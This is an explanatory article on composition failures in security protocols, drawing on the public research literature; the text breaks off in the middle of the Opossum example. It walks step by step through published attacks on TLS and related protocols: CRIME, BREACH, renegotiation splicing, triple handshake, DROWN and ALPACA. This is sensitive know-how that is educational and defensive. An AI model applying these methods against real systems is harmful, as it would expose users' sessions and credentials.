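# Security failures when independently sound mechanisms are combined

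## How can two sound security mechanisms fail when combined?

A security mechanism is hardware, software or a procedure that stops an attacker from doing something specific, such as reading a message or posing as a user. Most systems use more than one. A bank's website, for example, encrypts its traffic, proves its identity with a certificate and recognises returning customers by a cookie, and it also compresses its pages to save bandwidth. Composition means using two or more mechanisms in one system, whether in sequence, side by side or one on top of another. A composition failure is a security breach in the combined system that occurs even though each mechanism meets its own specification.

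*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) notes that access control lists, which state who may reach which machine or file, can be secure individually but open a breach when an administrator combines them. Proposals to combine licensing, attestation and metering on the chips that run AI carry the same risk. In each case, the problem starts where one mechanism relies on another or shares keys, state or messages with it.

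### What a security claim contains

Calling a mechanism "secure" means little without specifying the property it provides, the adversary against whom that property holds, and the assumptions it makes about its surroundings. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) works through all three for a two-message protocol. A challenger, B, wants to know that it is dealing with A at this moment. B sends A a nonce (a value meant for a single use, usually random), and A replies with a digital signature over the nonce and both parties' names. Only the holder of the private key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

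The property is that B accepts only if A answered this challenge, for B, after B sent it. The adversary controls the network, so it can read, drop, copy, delay and invent messages. It can also use any key it has obtained, but it cannot break the cryptography. The property depends on two assumptions. A's private key must be secret, or the adversary can sign in A's place. The nonce must be fresh, or the adversary can record one of A's answers and replay it when B sends the same nonce again. B's private key need not be secret, because an adversary who has it still cannot impersonate A to B. The adversary also cannot reuse an answer that A gave to another party, because that answer contains the other party's name and B rejects it.

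"Sound" therefore means sound under those assumptions. Every mechanism relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and when an engineer adds a second mechanism, it becomes part of those surroundings. It is often hard to find out whether the assumptions still hold. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that even when designers write an assumption down, it can be difficult to judge how far it holds in the deployed system, and how much of the guarantee is lost if it does not.

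### The parts of a secure connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, uses most of the other tools relevant here. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, which aims to give two parties a secure channel even when an attacker completely controls the network between them.

A connection opens with a handshake, in which the parties authenticate and agree on keys. The client sends a nonce, a list of the algorithms it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its choices and its own half, and both sides compute the same secret keys from the two halves. The server then sends a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an authority the client already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. It also signs the transcript, the record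 of all the handshake messages up to that point. Finally, each side sends a message authentication code (MAC) over the transcript, a short tag that only someone with the shared secret key can compute or check. A MAC does a similar job to a signature, but it cannot prove to an outsider which party made it, because both hold the same key.

Signing transcripts is meant to stop a man in the middle, an attacker who runs separate handshakes with the client and the server and relays traffic between them. If the attacker substitutes its own half of the key exchange, the client and server have different transcripts, and the client cannot verify the server's signature. If the attacker forwards everything unchanged, the signature verifies but the attacker never learns the keys. The signature is an example of binding, a cryptographic link proving that two messages, sessions or reports belong together.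 Here it ties the server's identity to the keys from this handshake.

The TLS specification does not cover how TLS and the application are joined. Rescorla leaves the designers of whatever runs on top of TLS to decide when a handshake begins and how to interpret the certificates.

### Remote attestation

A certificate shows whose server is at the other end of a connection, but not what software the server is running. In remote attestation, a device uses a signed report to prove its identity and what firmware or software it is running.

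In a typical design, the manufacturer gives each device its own private key, stored where ordinary software cannot read it. As the device starts up, it hashes its firmware, software or configuration. These hashes, called measurements, are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the original changes. When someone requests a report, the device signs the measurements along with a nonce from the requester, so that an old report cannot pass for a new one. A verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

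The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also publishes the TLS standard, names these roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An Attester produces Evidence, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party acts on the result. One of the document's examples is a bank's back-end system that refuses to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state.

Attestation has its own assumptions. The device key must stay secret, and the code that takes the measurements must report them accurately. Less obviously, the device key must never sign anything else that could be mistaken for a report.

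### Two sound parts and one key

Mittal and Thakkar show what happens when a system breaks that last assumption. They added a minimal attestation service to the two-message protocol described above. When A receives a request signed by a third party, C, it responds by signing some value together with the names A and B. Run alone, the attestation service needs only A's key to be secret, while the challenge protocol also needs a fresh nonce. In the combined system, both used the same key to sign messages of the same form, a value followed by A and then B.

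Their analysis software found two attacks. In the first, an adversary who has C's key takes B's challenge, has the attestation service sign it, and gives the result to B as A's answer. B accepts it, although A never took part in the challenge protocol. The combined system therefore depends on the secrecy of C's key, which neither mechanism needed for its own goal. The second attack requires no stolen key. The adversary sends A a value of its own choosing as an ordinary challenge, then delivers the signed answer to B as an attestation. No assumption about the secrecy of keys or the freshness of the nonce rules this out.

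Either of two small changes repairs the system: a label inside each signed message stating its purpose, or a separate key for each service. With labels, the combined system needs exactly the assumptions that its parts needed, even though they still share a key. Mittal and Thakkar prove more generally that, if attacks on the parts carry over to the whole, a combined system needs at least all of its parts' assumptions. It needs further assumptions if and only if some attack on it can succeed despite measures that stop every attack on the parts.

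This is a model of a small protocol, and a simple one. The next case happened on the public web.

### Compression before encryption

In September 2012 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME, an attack that recovered login cookies from encrypted web traffic. A login cookie is a string that a website gives the browser when the user signs in, and the browser sends it back with every request. Anyone who has it can act as the user.

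TLS at the time offered an optional feature that compressed data before encrypting it. Encryption hides a message's content but does not by itself hide its length. The IETF (2024) states in a draft of the current standard that TLS does not conceal the length of the data, though the endpoints may pad it. Compression shortens a message by replacing repeated strings with brief references to their earlier appearance, so the length an observer sees after encryption depends on the message's content.

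The attacker needs to see the size of the victim's encrypted traffic and to make the victim's browser send requests that include text the attacker chooses, for instance through a script on a web page. *Details on CRIME* (ritter.vg, 2012) gives a simplified example. The browser's request is 195 bytes long before compression and contains the secret cookie, which begins "sessionid=d8e8". The attacker adds a guess at the cookie's first character.

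| Attacker's text | Characters that repeat the cookie | Length after compression |
|---|---|---|
| sessionid=a | 10 | 187 bytes |
| sessionid=d | 11 | 186 bytes |

The right guess repeats one more character of the cookie, so the message is one byte shorter. The attacker keeps the "d" and moves on to the next position. The cookie in the example has 32 characters with 16 possible values each, so the attacker needs at most 16 × 32 = 512 guesses. Guessing the whole string at once could take up to 16³² guesses, a number with 39 digits.

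Real compression also gives common characters shorter codes, so a wrong guess can produce shorter output than the right one, and attackers have to correct for that. The correction takes little work, though. According to the news report *CRIME Attack Uses Compression Ratio of TLS Requests as Side Channel*, the attack can take as few as six requests per byte of cookie.

nickm (2012), in *Some thoughts on the CRIME attack*, a post for the Tor anonymity project, lists what had to come together. TLS left length visible and allowed compression first, compressed length depended on content, the browser sent the same secret over and over, and the attacker could get text into the same compressed stream as the secret. A review of the cipher would have found nothing amiss, and nor would a review of the compression code. As the post puts it, "you can't just look at the encryption layer".

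Browser makers responded by switching off TLS compression, and TLS 1.3 removed it. But web servers commonly compress their pages before TLS handles them, and Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013), in *BREACH*, used this to extract a secret token from Microsoft's Outlook Web Access. They succeeded about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds, and the method does not depend on the TLS version or cipher. Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre (2015), in *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)*, knew of no remedy within TLS. Applications can solve the problem by never compressing secrets together with text that an outsider can choose, but Gluck and colleagues warn that this can be tedious and, in some applications, highly impractical.

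*Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext* (Kelsey, 2002) described the leak ten years before CRIME. Yet about 42% of web servers still supported TLS compression in 2012, according to survey figures cited on ritter.vg.

### Five causes

Composition failures have five common causes, and a single failure can have more than one of them.

With *missing binding*, two messages, sessions or reports each pass inspection, but nothing proves that they belong together. TLS renegotiation had this gap, which let a server treat an attacker's data as the start of a client's session. A public-key extension to Kerberos, a widely used login system, had it too. According to Mittal and Thakkar, researchers found in 2005 that an insider could relay another client's request under the insider's own name and learn the session keys. The researchers proposed including the client's identity in the data the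 server signs.

Shared keys without domain separation caused the failure in the attestation example. Domain separation means giving each purpose its own keys or labels, so that a recipient rejects a message made for one purpose if it is used for another. Systems often omit it. Rescorla observes that some protocols commonly use one certificate for both the client and server roles, and that nobody has analysed this arrangement extensively.

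*Shared or confused state* arises when one part leaves behind data that another part misinterprets. Several internet protocols have a command, STARTTLS, that upgrades a plain connection to an encrypted one. Sheffer and colleagues describe implementations that buffered commands received before the upgrade and executed them afterward, so commands an attacker had injected in plaintext ran as if they had arrived over the encrypted connection. The fix is to require an empty buffer before TLS negotiation starts.

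Sound mechanisms can also fail together when one relies on *an assumption that another part violates*. Suppose a company runs the two-message protocol above and also installs a backup service that copies every private key to a central server, so that staff can recover from a broken laptop. The backup and the signature check both work as specified. But B's conclusion depended on only A having A's key, and now whoever runs the backup server can sign as A.

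Combined mechanisms can fail when information leaks through a channel that none of their specifications covers. In CRIME, that channel was message length, and nickm warned that the time compression takes might also reveal secrets.

In an ordinary bug, by contrast, one part fails to meet its own specification. Heartbleed, which affected a large share of the internet in 2014, came from a missing bounds check in TLS software. A reviewer could have found the mistake by reading that code alone, and correcting that code fixed the problem. The STARTTLS flaw is harder to classify. Sheffer and colleagues place it in the application's code rather than in TLS, which makes it look like a bug, but the leftover commands did harm only because TLS took over partway through the conversation. CRIME was a failure of combination, because it was repaired by no longer compressing data before encrypting it, without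 changing either algorithm.

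## How did TLS renegotiation let an attacker's data pass as a client's?

Before version 1.3, TLS allowed either side to start a new handshake on an open connection. This feature, renegotiation, let the parties refresh their keys, move to a stronger cipher or replace an expiring certificate without disconnecting. Web servers also used it to request a client certificate, which proves who the user is.

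A server often cannot tell when a connection starts whether it needs a client certificate. Suppose a site has public pages and one directory that only certificate holders may open. The client names the page it wants only after the first handshake. If the page is in the restricted directory, the server renegotiates, checks the client's certificate and then answers. The second handshake is encrypted with keys from the first, so eavesdroppers cannot see the certificate.

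Each handshake is sound by itself. After the first, the client has a secure channel to a server whose certificate it has checked, and the server has a secure channel to an unidentified party. After the second, the server has a secure channel to the owner of a client certificate. Neither handshake proves that the unidentified party is that owner. Ray and Dispensa (2009), in *Renegotiating TLS*, showed that an attacker could use this gap to send data ahead of a client's and have the server attribute all of it to the client.

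### The attack, message by message

The attacker controls the network between client and server but has no stolen keys.

1. The client opens a connection and sends its hello, the first message of a handshake. The attacker intercepts the hello and holds it back.
2. The attacker completes its own handshake with the server, without a client certificate. The two now share a set of keys.
3. Under those keys, the attacker sends the beginning of a web request and leaves it unfinished.
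4. The attacker encrypts the client's hello with the same keys and sends it on. The server treats a hello inside an open connection as a request to renegotiate.
5. The attacker relays the rest of the handshake, removing its own layer of encryption in one direction and adding it in the other. The client sees an ordinary first handshake with the correct certificate, so the browser shows no warning.
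6. The client and the server switch to new keys, which the attacker does not have. The client sends its request under the new keys, and the attacker passes it along unread.
7. The server appends the client's request to the unfinished one and processes the result as a single request.

In Ray and Dispensa's example, the client wants the page good.html, and its browser attaches a login cookie. The server ends up with this:

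| Line the server reads | Who sent it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /evil/doEvil.php?evilStuff=here HTTP/1.1` | Attacker | Names the action the server will carry out |
| `Host: example.com` | Attacker | Names the site |
| `Connection: close` | Attacker | Tells the server to hang up after replying |
| `X-ignore-what-comes-next: GET /good.html HTTP/1.1` | Attacker up to the colon, then the client | Turns the client's request into the value of a meaningless header |
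| `Cookie: AuthMe=Now` | Client | Authorises the request |

The attacker stopped in the middle of the fourth line, after inventing a header name. The client's request line therefore becomes the value of that header, and web servers ignore headers they do not recognise. The server still reads the cookie on the next line and applies it to the attacker's request. The attacker cannot read the reply, which is encrypted with the new keys, but does not need to if the request makes a payment or changes a password.

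This version works on servers that let the client start a renegotiation, and Ray and Dispensa made it work against the Apache web server. If only the server can start one, an attacker can trigger it by first requesting a page that requires a client certificate or a stronger cipher. The certificate case does not need a cookie. HTTP, the protocol for web requests, has no response that makes a client resend its request over the newly authenticated channel, so the server applies the certificate retroactively to a request that arrived before it. Ray and Dispensa called this the "authentication gap" and demonstrated it on recent versions of Apache and Microsoft's IIS.

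Other protocols were open to the same attack. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, describe a version for e-mail in which the attacker's prefix is a command that writes text somewhere the attacker can read. The server then writes the client's next message there, including the client's password. They judged protocols less vulnerable if the client must wait for an answer over TLS before it sends anything sensitive.

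### One connection, two peers

The web server's software treated everything arriving on one connection as coming from one party, but TLS had never guaranteed that. Either side could present a different certificate during renegotiation, and some applications relied on this. TLS software also tended to deliver incoming data as one continuous stream of bytes without marking where a handshake had occurred, so even a careful application might have been unable to tell which bytes came before the handshake.

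The missing binding was exploitable because the server carried state across the renegotiation, keeping the unfinished request in its buffer after the party at the other end had changed. Ray and Dispensa traced the problem to vague specifications of how TLS and applications should interact. Many servers could avoid it by refusing to renegotiate. Sites that needed client certificates had worse options, such as requiring a certificate from every visitor, which would shut out the public, or moving the restricted pages to a separate network address.

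### Tying each handshake to the one before

The IETF published a fix in February 2010, three months after the paper. The new standard, RFC 5746, requires each renegotiation to refer to the handshake before it.

The two MACs that end a handshake are sent in Finished messages, and each was 12 bytes long in the TLS versions then in use. Under RFC 5746, both sides store both MACs. When they renegotiate, the client's hello must include the client's MAC from the previous handshake, and the server's hello must include both MACs. Each side compares what it receives with what it stored, and aborts if they differ. In the first handshake on a connection, the field for these values is empty because there is no previous handshake.

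In the 2009 attack, the client is making its first handshake, so it sends an empty field. The server is renegotiating and expects the field to contain the Finished value from its handshake with the attacker, so it aborts. The attacker knows that value because it took part in the handshake, but adding it to the client's hello would make the new handshake fail, because the client and server would compute their Finished messages over different transcripts. Each new Finished value also covers a hello that contains the previous one, which ties each handshake to all the earlier ones on the connection.

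Both the client and the server had to upgrade. A client connecting to an old server cannot tell whether it is under attack, because it sees only one normal handshake either way. It can refuse to connect, but Rescorla and colleagues expected this to cut clients off from many servers that never renegotiated and were in no danger. An upgraded server can simply decline to renegotiate with old clients.

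RFC 5746 did not stop either side from changing its certificate, and Rescorla and colleagues warned that this might surprise application developers. The extension was meant to ensure that the same two parties stayed at the ends of the connection, whatever certificates they presented. It could do this only if Finished values differed between connections.

### Two sessions with one secret

A third TLS feature, session resumption, removed that difference. A full handshake takes several round trips and some slow public-key computation. It produces a session, which consists of a master secret and a record of the algorithms and certificates. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the master secret. Resumption lets a client reuse the session on a new connection without repeating the full handshake. The two sides exchange fresh nonces, derive new keys from the old master secret and send Finished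 messages, but no certificates. Each accepts the other because it has the master secret, which is sufficient if only the original two parties have it.

In 2014 Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, showed that an attacker could give two different sessions the same master secret. TLS 1.2 computed it like this:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client nonce + server nonce)

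PRF stands for pseudorandom function, which mixes its inputs into an unpredictable key. The pre-master secret is the result of the key exchange, and the plus sign joins the two nonces end to end. The formula does not include the parties' certificates.

The attack involves a client C, an honest server S and a malicious server A. C connects to A knowingly, perhaps because a web page loads an image from A. Three handshakes follow.

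During the full handshake with C, A opens its own connection to S. A passes C's nonce to S and S's nonce to C, but sends C its own certificate. In the RSA key exchange, one of the methods TLS then offered, the client chooses the pre-master secret and encrypts it with the public key in the server's certificate. C therefore encrypts it for A, and A decrypts it and re-encrypts it for S. Both sessions now have the same inputs and so the same master secret, which A also knows. But their transcripts differ because one contains A's certificate and the other contains S's, so RFC 5746 would stop A from splicing the connections together at this point.

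C later resumes its session on a new connection to A, and A resumes its own session with S. A can forward every handshake message unchanged, because resumption involves no certificates and both sessions use the same master secret. The two new connections therefore have the same keys, transcript and Finished values. A can read and write on both, and it sends S the data it wants to pass off as C's.

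The server, S, starts a renegotiation to ask for a client certificate, for instance because the attacker, A, has requested a protected page. A relays the whole handshake unaltered. The hello from the client, C, includes the Finished value from C's resumption with A. S has stored an identical value, so the check in RFC 5746 passes on both sides. C proves its identity with its certificate and agrees with S on keys that A does not have. S then treats the data A sent earlier as C's.

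Switching from RSA to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange did not prevent this. In Diffie-Hellman, both sides work with remainders after division by a prime p. Each raises a shared base g to a secret power, sends the result, and raises the number it receives to its own secret power, so both get the same number. TLS let the server choose p, and mainstream software did not fully check that it was prime, because the test was slow.

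Suppose S's public value is P. A tells C to use P(P−1) as the modulus in place of the prime. Any positive power of P then leaves the remainder P when divided by the modulus. If P is 5, for example, the modulus is 20, and 5² = 25 and 5³ = 125 both leave 5. C raises P to its secret power, so it gets P whatever its secret is. A sends g to S as if it were C's public value, and S raises g to its own secret power, which also gives P. Both sessions again have the same pre-master secret.

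A fixed list of good primes would not have been a complete defence, because a public value of −1 often forces the same result on both connections. Bhargavan and colleagues found that all web browsers accepted −1, as did about 12% of the servers among the top 10,000 sites that supported this exchange.

### The assumption inside the patch

RFC 5746 relied on each Finished value being unique to one connection. This was reasonable for full handshakes, whose transcripts include the server's certificate, but a resumption's transcript does not identify either party. Resumption relied in turn on no two sessions having the same master secret, which TLS did not ensure. A fix for the interaction between two features can thus depend on a property that a third feature breaks, and engineers who test the fix only against the original attack will miss this. In 2009, Ray and Dispensa had regarded resumption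 as an optimisation with no security role, and had even considered requiring it during renegotiation as a defence.

The triple handshake attack does not contradict any of the earlier published proofs that the TLS handshake was secure. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, most of those proofs left out both renegotiation and resumption, one covered only resumption, and another covered only renegotiation. A proof that included both relied on the application to handle the change from one session to the next correctly.

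### Who was exposed

The full attack required several conditions. C had to use the same certificate with A as with S, which is plausible for certificates that serve as a general proof of identity. S had to request client certificates through renegotiation. Few servers did, but Bhargavan and colleagues note that banks, certificate authorities and private-network services were among them. C also had to accept a change of server certificate, from A's in the full handshake to S's in the renegotiation. The researchers tested browsers, web libraries, mail programs and other clients, and the vast majority accepted the change silently.

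That last condition let browser makers block the attack quickly by refusing a new server certificate during renegotiation. ImperialViolet's *TLS Triple Handshakes* (2014), a blog post from the day the attack became public, advised against panic because the vast majority of users had never used a client certificate. But it predicted more concrete problems with channel binding.

Channel binding is meant to stop a malicious server from relaying a user's login messages to an honest server and logging in as that user. When a login takes place inside a TLS connection, the login protocol includes a value that identifies that connection. A relayed login involves two connections, so the values should not match. One common value, tls-unique, was the first Finished message of the latest handshake.

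After the resumption step above, tls-unique is the same on both of A's connections. A can then relay C's login under SCRAM, a password protocol used in mail and chat, and S accepts A as C. The attack needs no client certificate or renegotiation, but C must still accept A's certificate. Google's Channel ID, which tied login cookies to a key stored in the browser, failed for the same reason. The browser proved it had the key by signing the transcript, and A could present that signature to S because the transcripts were identical.

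PEAP, a login protocol for wireless networks, normally combined a key from the TLS connection with a key from the user's login, so A could relay the login but not use the result. But when a device reconnected, PEAP resumed the TLS session, skipped the login, and relied only on the TLS key, which A had. After relaying one login, A could therefore reconnect as the user without the user's involvement. The browser fix did not protect SCRAM or PEAP.

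### Repairing the master secret, then removing renegotiation

Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, corrected the formula itself. Their standard, RFC 7627, replaces the two nonces with a hash of the handshake:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", hash of the handshake messages)

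The hash covers every message from the client's hello through its key exchange message, including the nonces, the choice of algorithms and any certificates. In the triple handshake, C's handshake with A includes A's certificate, while A's handshake with S includes S's certificate. The hashes therefore differ, as do the master secrets, and A can no longer forward a resumption between C and S. If A completes each resumption separately, the Finished values differ and RFC 5746 works as intended. Client and server must both support the extension. When they resume a session created without it, the client must disable renegotiation and tls-unique on that connection.

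The hash in RFC 7627 covers only the messages sent before a cut-off partway through the handshake, so the RFC assumes that nothing important comes later, as its text acknowledges. Some servers later send a session ticket, an encrypted copy of the session for the client to keep, and a man in the middle might get a client to store the wrong one. Bhargavan and colleagues knew of no attack that used this, but they warned that future extensions could reopen the problem by adding important messages after the cut-off.

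TLS 1.3 removed renegotiation. Rescorla specifies that a server must close an established connection if it receives a new hello on it. Separate messages now refresh keys and request a client certificate after the handshake. A client needs the connection's current keys to answer such a request, so it must be either the original client or a party to whom that client gave the keys. This closes the gap that Ray and Dispensa exploited. TLS 1.3 also removed the RSA key exchange and custom Diffie-Hellman groups, which A used to synchronise its two sessions, and it does not define tls-unique.

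Resumption still exists, but in a different form. The client keeps a key derived from the original handshake and uses it to compute a MAC in the new handshake. Because that key depends on the original handshake's transcript, Rescorla describes the new connection as cryptographically tied to the old one.

TLS 1.3 also accepts shared keys that the parties set up outside TLS, but Rescorla forbids software from using such a key together with certificates unless another specification permits it. A client might share one key with two different servers, which would put the same secret behind two connections, as in the triple handshake. An existing extension allows the combination, but Rescorla cautions that the extension has not been analyzed as thoroughly as TLS 1.3.

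## How can one protocol be used to break another?

The triple handshake attack exploited three features of a single protocol. Separate protocols can also interfere with each other if they share a key, even if different people designed them for unrelated purposes. In a cross-protocol attack, the attacker uses messages or responses from one protocol, or one mode of a protocol, to break another.

*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who deliberately designs a new protocol that is strong when used alone but breaks a target protocol when the two share key material. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) restates the result more generally: for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share some secret.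 A security proof for one protocol therefore cannot cover every protocol that might later use its key.

Some of these constructions are unrealistic, but Canetti and colleagues note that the 1998 paper also contains many realistic ones. Cases in real use were harder to find. Keromytis's mailing-list post *Re: chosen protocol attack* (1997) quotes John Kelsey as having had "a hard time finding one" until other researchers at a workshop supplied several.

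### A login that signs a contract

Suppose Alice has a smart card whose private key signs any 32-byte value it receives. Her employer uses the card in two protocols.

Protocol A logs her in. It works like Mittal and Thakkar's two-message protocol, except that the card signs only the server's random 32-byte challenge, without any names.

Protocol B signs documents. Alice reads and approves a document on her screen, her computer hashes it to 32 bytes, and the card signs the hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second document with the same hash, so the signature commits Alice only to what she read.

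An attacker who controls the network writes a contract that Alice would never accept and computes its hash. When she next logs in, the attacker replaces the server's challenge with that hash, and her card signs it. Alice sees a failed login and tries again. The attacker attaches the signature to the contract, and it passes every check in protocol B. The card cannot detect the substitution because a hash looks random, as a challenge should.

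The attack does not work in the other direction. To log in as Alice, the attacker would need a document whose hash equals the server's challenge, which is infeasible to find. If protocol B signed short documents without hashing them, the attacker could submit the challenge as a document.

Canetti and colleagues recommend domain separation, in which the signer signs a hash of the challenge and its purpose, never the challenge alone. This works reliably only if every protocol that uses the key does it. They illustrate domain separation with a protocol in which a server gives A and B a shared key. Every message carries the protocol's name, the run number and its place in the sequence. In the fourth message, B proves to A that it has the key by encrypting a hash of these labels along with a nonce.

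An application then uses the same key to check that guards are at their posts. The application sends a monitoring device a challenge, and the device encrypts whatever it receives. Suppose that A is such a device and that the application may use the key before the handshake has finished. The attacker blocks the third message, so B never gets the key, and sends A the unencrypted contents of the fourth message as a challenge. A encrypts them, and the attacker returns the result to A as B's proof. A concludes that B is present, although B took no part.

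One remedy is to derive two independent keys from the shared key, one for the handshake and one for the application. The Internet Key Exchange protocol, which many private networks use, does this. But designers often have practical reasons to reuse keys, since certificates cost money and smart cards have little storage.

### DROWN: an old protocol with the same key

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use SSLv2, a 1990s predecessor of TLS, to decrypt TLS sessions whose clients had never used SSLv2. The attack required that the TLS server's RSA key also be used for SSLv2 somewhere. Researchers had found serious flaws in SSLv2 soon after its release, but leaving it enabled on a server seemed harmless because most modern clients no longer supported it by 2016.

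The attack builds on one that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. In the RSA key exchange, the client pads the pre-master secret to a fixed format that begins with the bytes 0 and 2, treats the result as a number m, and sends c = mᵉ mod N, where e and N are the server's public key. Anyone can choose a number s and multiply c by sᵉ to get an encryption of m × s mod N without knowing m. Bleichenbacher's attacker sends the server many of these ciphertexts and observes which ones the server accepts as correctly padded. Each acceptance shows that m × s mod N lies in a narrow range, and after enough of them only one value of m is possible.

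The standard countermeasure hides whether the padding was correct. If the padding is wrong, the server substitutes a random secret and continues. A TLS server then waits for the client to prove that it has the key, so the attacker sees the connection fail either way.

SSLv2 servers used the same countermeasure, but they sent an encrypted message before the client had proved anything. SSLv2 also had deliberately weak "export" ciphers, in which only five bytes of the key were secret. Aviram and colleagues combined these facts as follows:

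1. The attacker sends an altered ciphertext to the SSLv2 server, chooses an export cipher and records the server's encrypted reply.
2. The attacker tries all 2⁴⁰ possible values of the five secret bytes until one decrypts the reply. This reveals which secret the server used.
3. The attacker sends the same ciphertext again. If the padding was correct, the server uses the same secret as before. If not, it has made up a new random one, and the old secret no longer works.

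The attacker can therefore use the countermeasure itself to learn whether the padding was correct. A positive result also reveals the last five bytes of the plaintext, which speeds up the rest of the search.

A TLS secret is 48 bytes long, but the SSLv2 server accepts only five, so the attacker multiplies recorded TLS ciphertexts by fractions such as 7/8 until one decrypts to a form the server accepts. With typical settings, this lets the attacker decrypt about one recorded session in 1,000, which may be enough to get a password or login cookie. The full attack takes about 40,000 connections to the server and 2⁵⁰ trial decryptions. Aviram and colleagues did the computation in under eight hours on rented Amazon machines, for $440.

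They also scanned the internet to see how many servers were exposed:

| Type of server | Supported SSLv2 itself | Key exposed through SSLv2 on any server |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, all | 17% | 33% |
| HTTPS, certificate trusted by browsers | 10% | 22% |
| Mail delivery (SMTP, port 25) | 28% | 50% |
| Mail retrieval (POP3, port 110) | 10% | 42% |

Nearly half of the exposed HTTPS servers did not run SSLv2 but shared a key with a server that did, often a mail server. Mail servers that cannot agree on encryption usually send messages in plaintext, so many operators enabled every old protocol version because they assumed bad encryption was better than none. They overlooked the other servers that the same key protected.

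An attacker could also use a server's support for SSLv2 to impersonate it over QUIC, a protocol that Google had recently designed, even if the server had never run QUIC. RSA uses the same operation for decrypting and signing, so the SSLv2 server could also help forge signatures. QUIC relied on a configuration message signed with the server's key, and an attacker who forged one such message could impersonate the server indefinitely. Aviram and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost $9.5 million, or far less against servers with certain bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Google restricted QUIC to approved servers and planned to change the standard.

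DROWN is only partly a composition failure, because SSLv2 was already insecure for its own users. The OpenSSL bugs also cut the attack to under a minute on a single processor for 26% of HTTPS servers. But the $440 version works against any correct implementation of SSLv2 with export ciphers, and it can decrypt TLS sessions that follow the TLS specification because servers use the same key for both protocols without domain separation.

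OpenSSL responded by making the vulnerable configuration impossible. Separate keys would have stopped an attacker who only recorded traffic, but not necessarily one who could intercept connections. There was no widely supported way to mark a certificate as being for a particular protocol, so an attacker who could intercept connections could use any certificate with a matching name.

### ALPACA: one certificate for several services

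A TLS certificate names a host, such as www.bank.com, or a family of hosts, such as *.bank.com. It does not specify whether the host serves web pages, mail or files, and TLS does not authenticate the network address or port that the client connects to. *ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) showed that a man in the middle can therefore divert a browser's connection to another server. The browser accepts that server if the server's certificate also covers the hostname the browser requested.

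Suppose a bank uses a certificate for *.bank.com on both its website and its file server, which speaks the File Transfer Protocol (FTP). The victim visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send www.bank.com a request with FTP commands in its body. The attacker diverts the connection to the file server. The handshake succeeds because the certificate covers both servers, so the file server receives the web request. Some FTP servers skip the lines they do not recognise and carry out the FTP commands. Depending on the server, the attacker can get it to store the victim's login cookie in a file the attacker can read, or to return a script that the browser runs as if it came from the bank's website.

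The browser, the web server and the file server all work as expected, and Brinkmann and colleagues call the breach "an emergent property" of how the attacker recombines them. ALPACA is therefore closer to a pure composition failure than DROWN, although it depends on how tolerant each program is. The researchers tested 25 popular mail and FTP servers and found that 13 were exploitable. Internet Explorer and the old version of Edge were vulnerable to every variant because they look for scripts even in replies that are not valid web pages. The other browsers allowed at least some attacks through FTP.

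An internet-wide scan found 1.4 million web servers whose names matched a trusted certificate on a mail or FTP server. For about 114,000 of them, the mail or FTP server ran exploitable software. The attacker must also control the victim's network connection and get the victim to open a malicious page.

Giving each service its own hostname and certificate would prevent the diversion, but APNIC's *ALPACA attack* (2021) says that site operators cannot always do this and that checks in the application can stop only known attacks. The more general fix uses two fields that clients can include in the TLS hello. Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN) lists the protocols the client is willing to use, and Server Name Indication (SNI) gives the hostname it is trying to reach. In the example, the browser's hello would list only versions of HTTP and name www.bank.com, so the FTP server could detect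 that the connection was not meant for it. The attacker cannot change these fields undetected, because both sides authenticate the handshake transcript.

ALPN and SNI let several services share one address. Their designers did not intend them as security features, and many mail and FTP servers ignored them. Brinkmann and colleagues proposed that servers check both strictly and abort on a mismatch, and found that this would not cause compatibility problems. The IETF later recommended strict ALPN checking for TLS.

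### Opossum: two variants under one label

*Opossum Attack* (Merget, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) showed that two parties can name the same protocol in ALPN and still speak it differently, which breaks an assumption behind strict ALPN checking. Many protocols can start TLS in two ways. With *implicit TLS*, the client connects to a dedicated port and starts the handshake at once. With *opportunistic TLS*, the client connects in plaintext and then asks to upgrade, for example with the STARTTLS command. Both variants use the same ALPN label, but in some protocols they differ in which side sends the first message after the handshake.

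In ordinary HTTPS, which uses implicit TLS, the browser sends the first message. In the opportunistic variant of HTTP, the client has already sent its request in plaintext, so the server speaks first and answers it. In the researchers' example, a browser wants a page called /cat:

1. The browser opens an HTTPS connection, and the attacker holds back its hello.
2. The attacker connects to the server's plaintext port, requests /dog and asks to upgrade to TLS. The server agrees.
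3. The attacker forwards the browser's hello and the rest of the handshake unchanged. The browser and the server now share keys that the attacker does not have.
4. The browser requests /cat, and the attacker blocks the request. The server sends /dog, and the browser accepts it as the answer.

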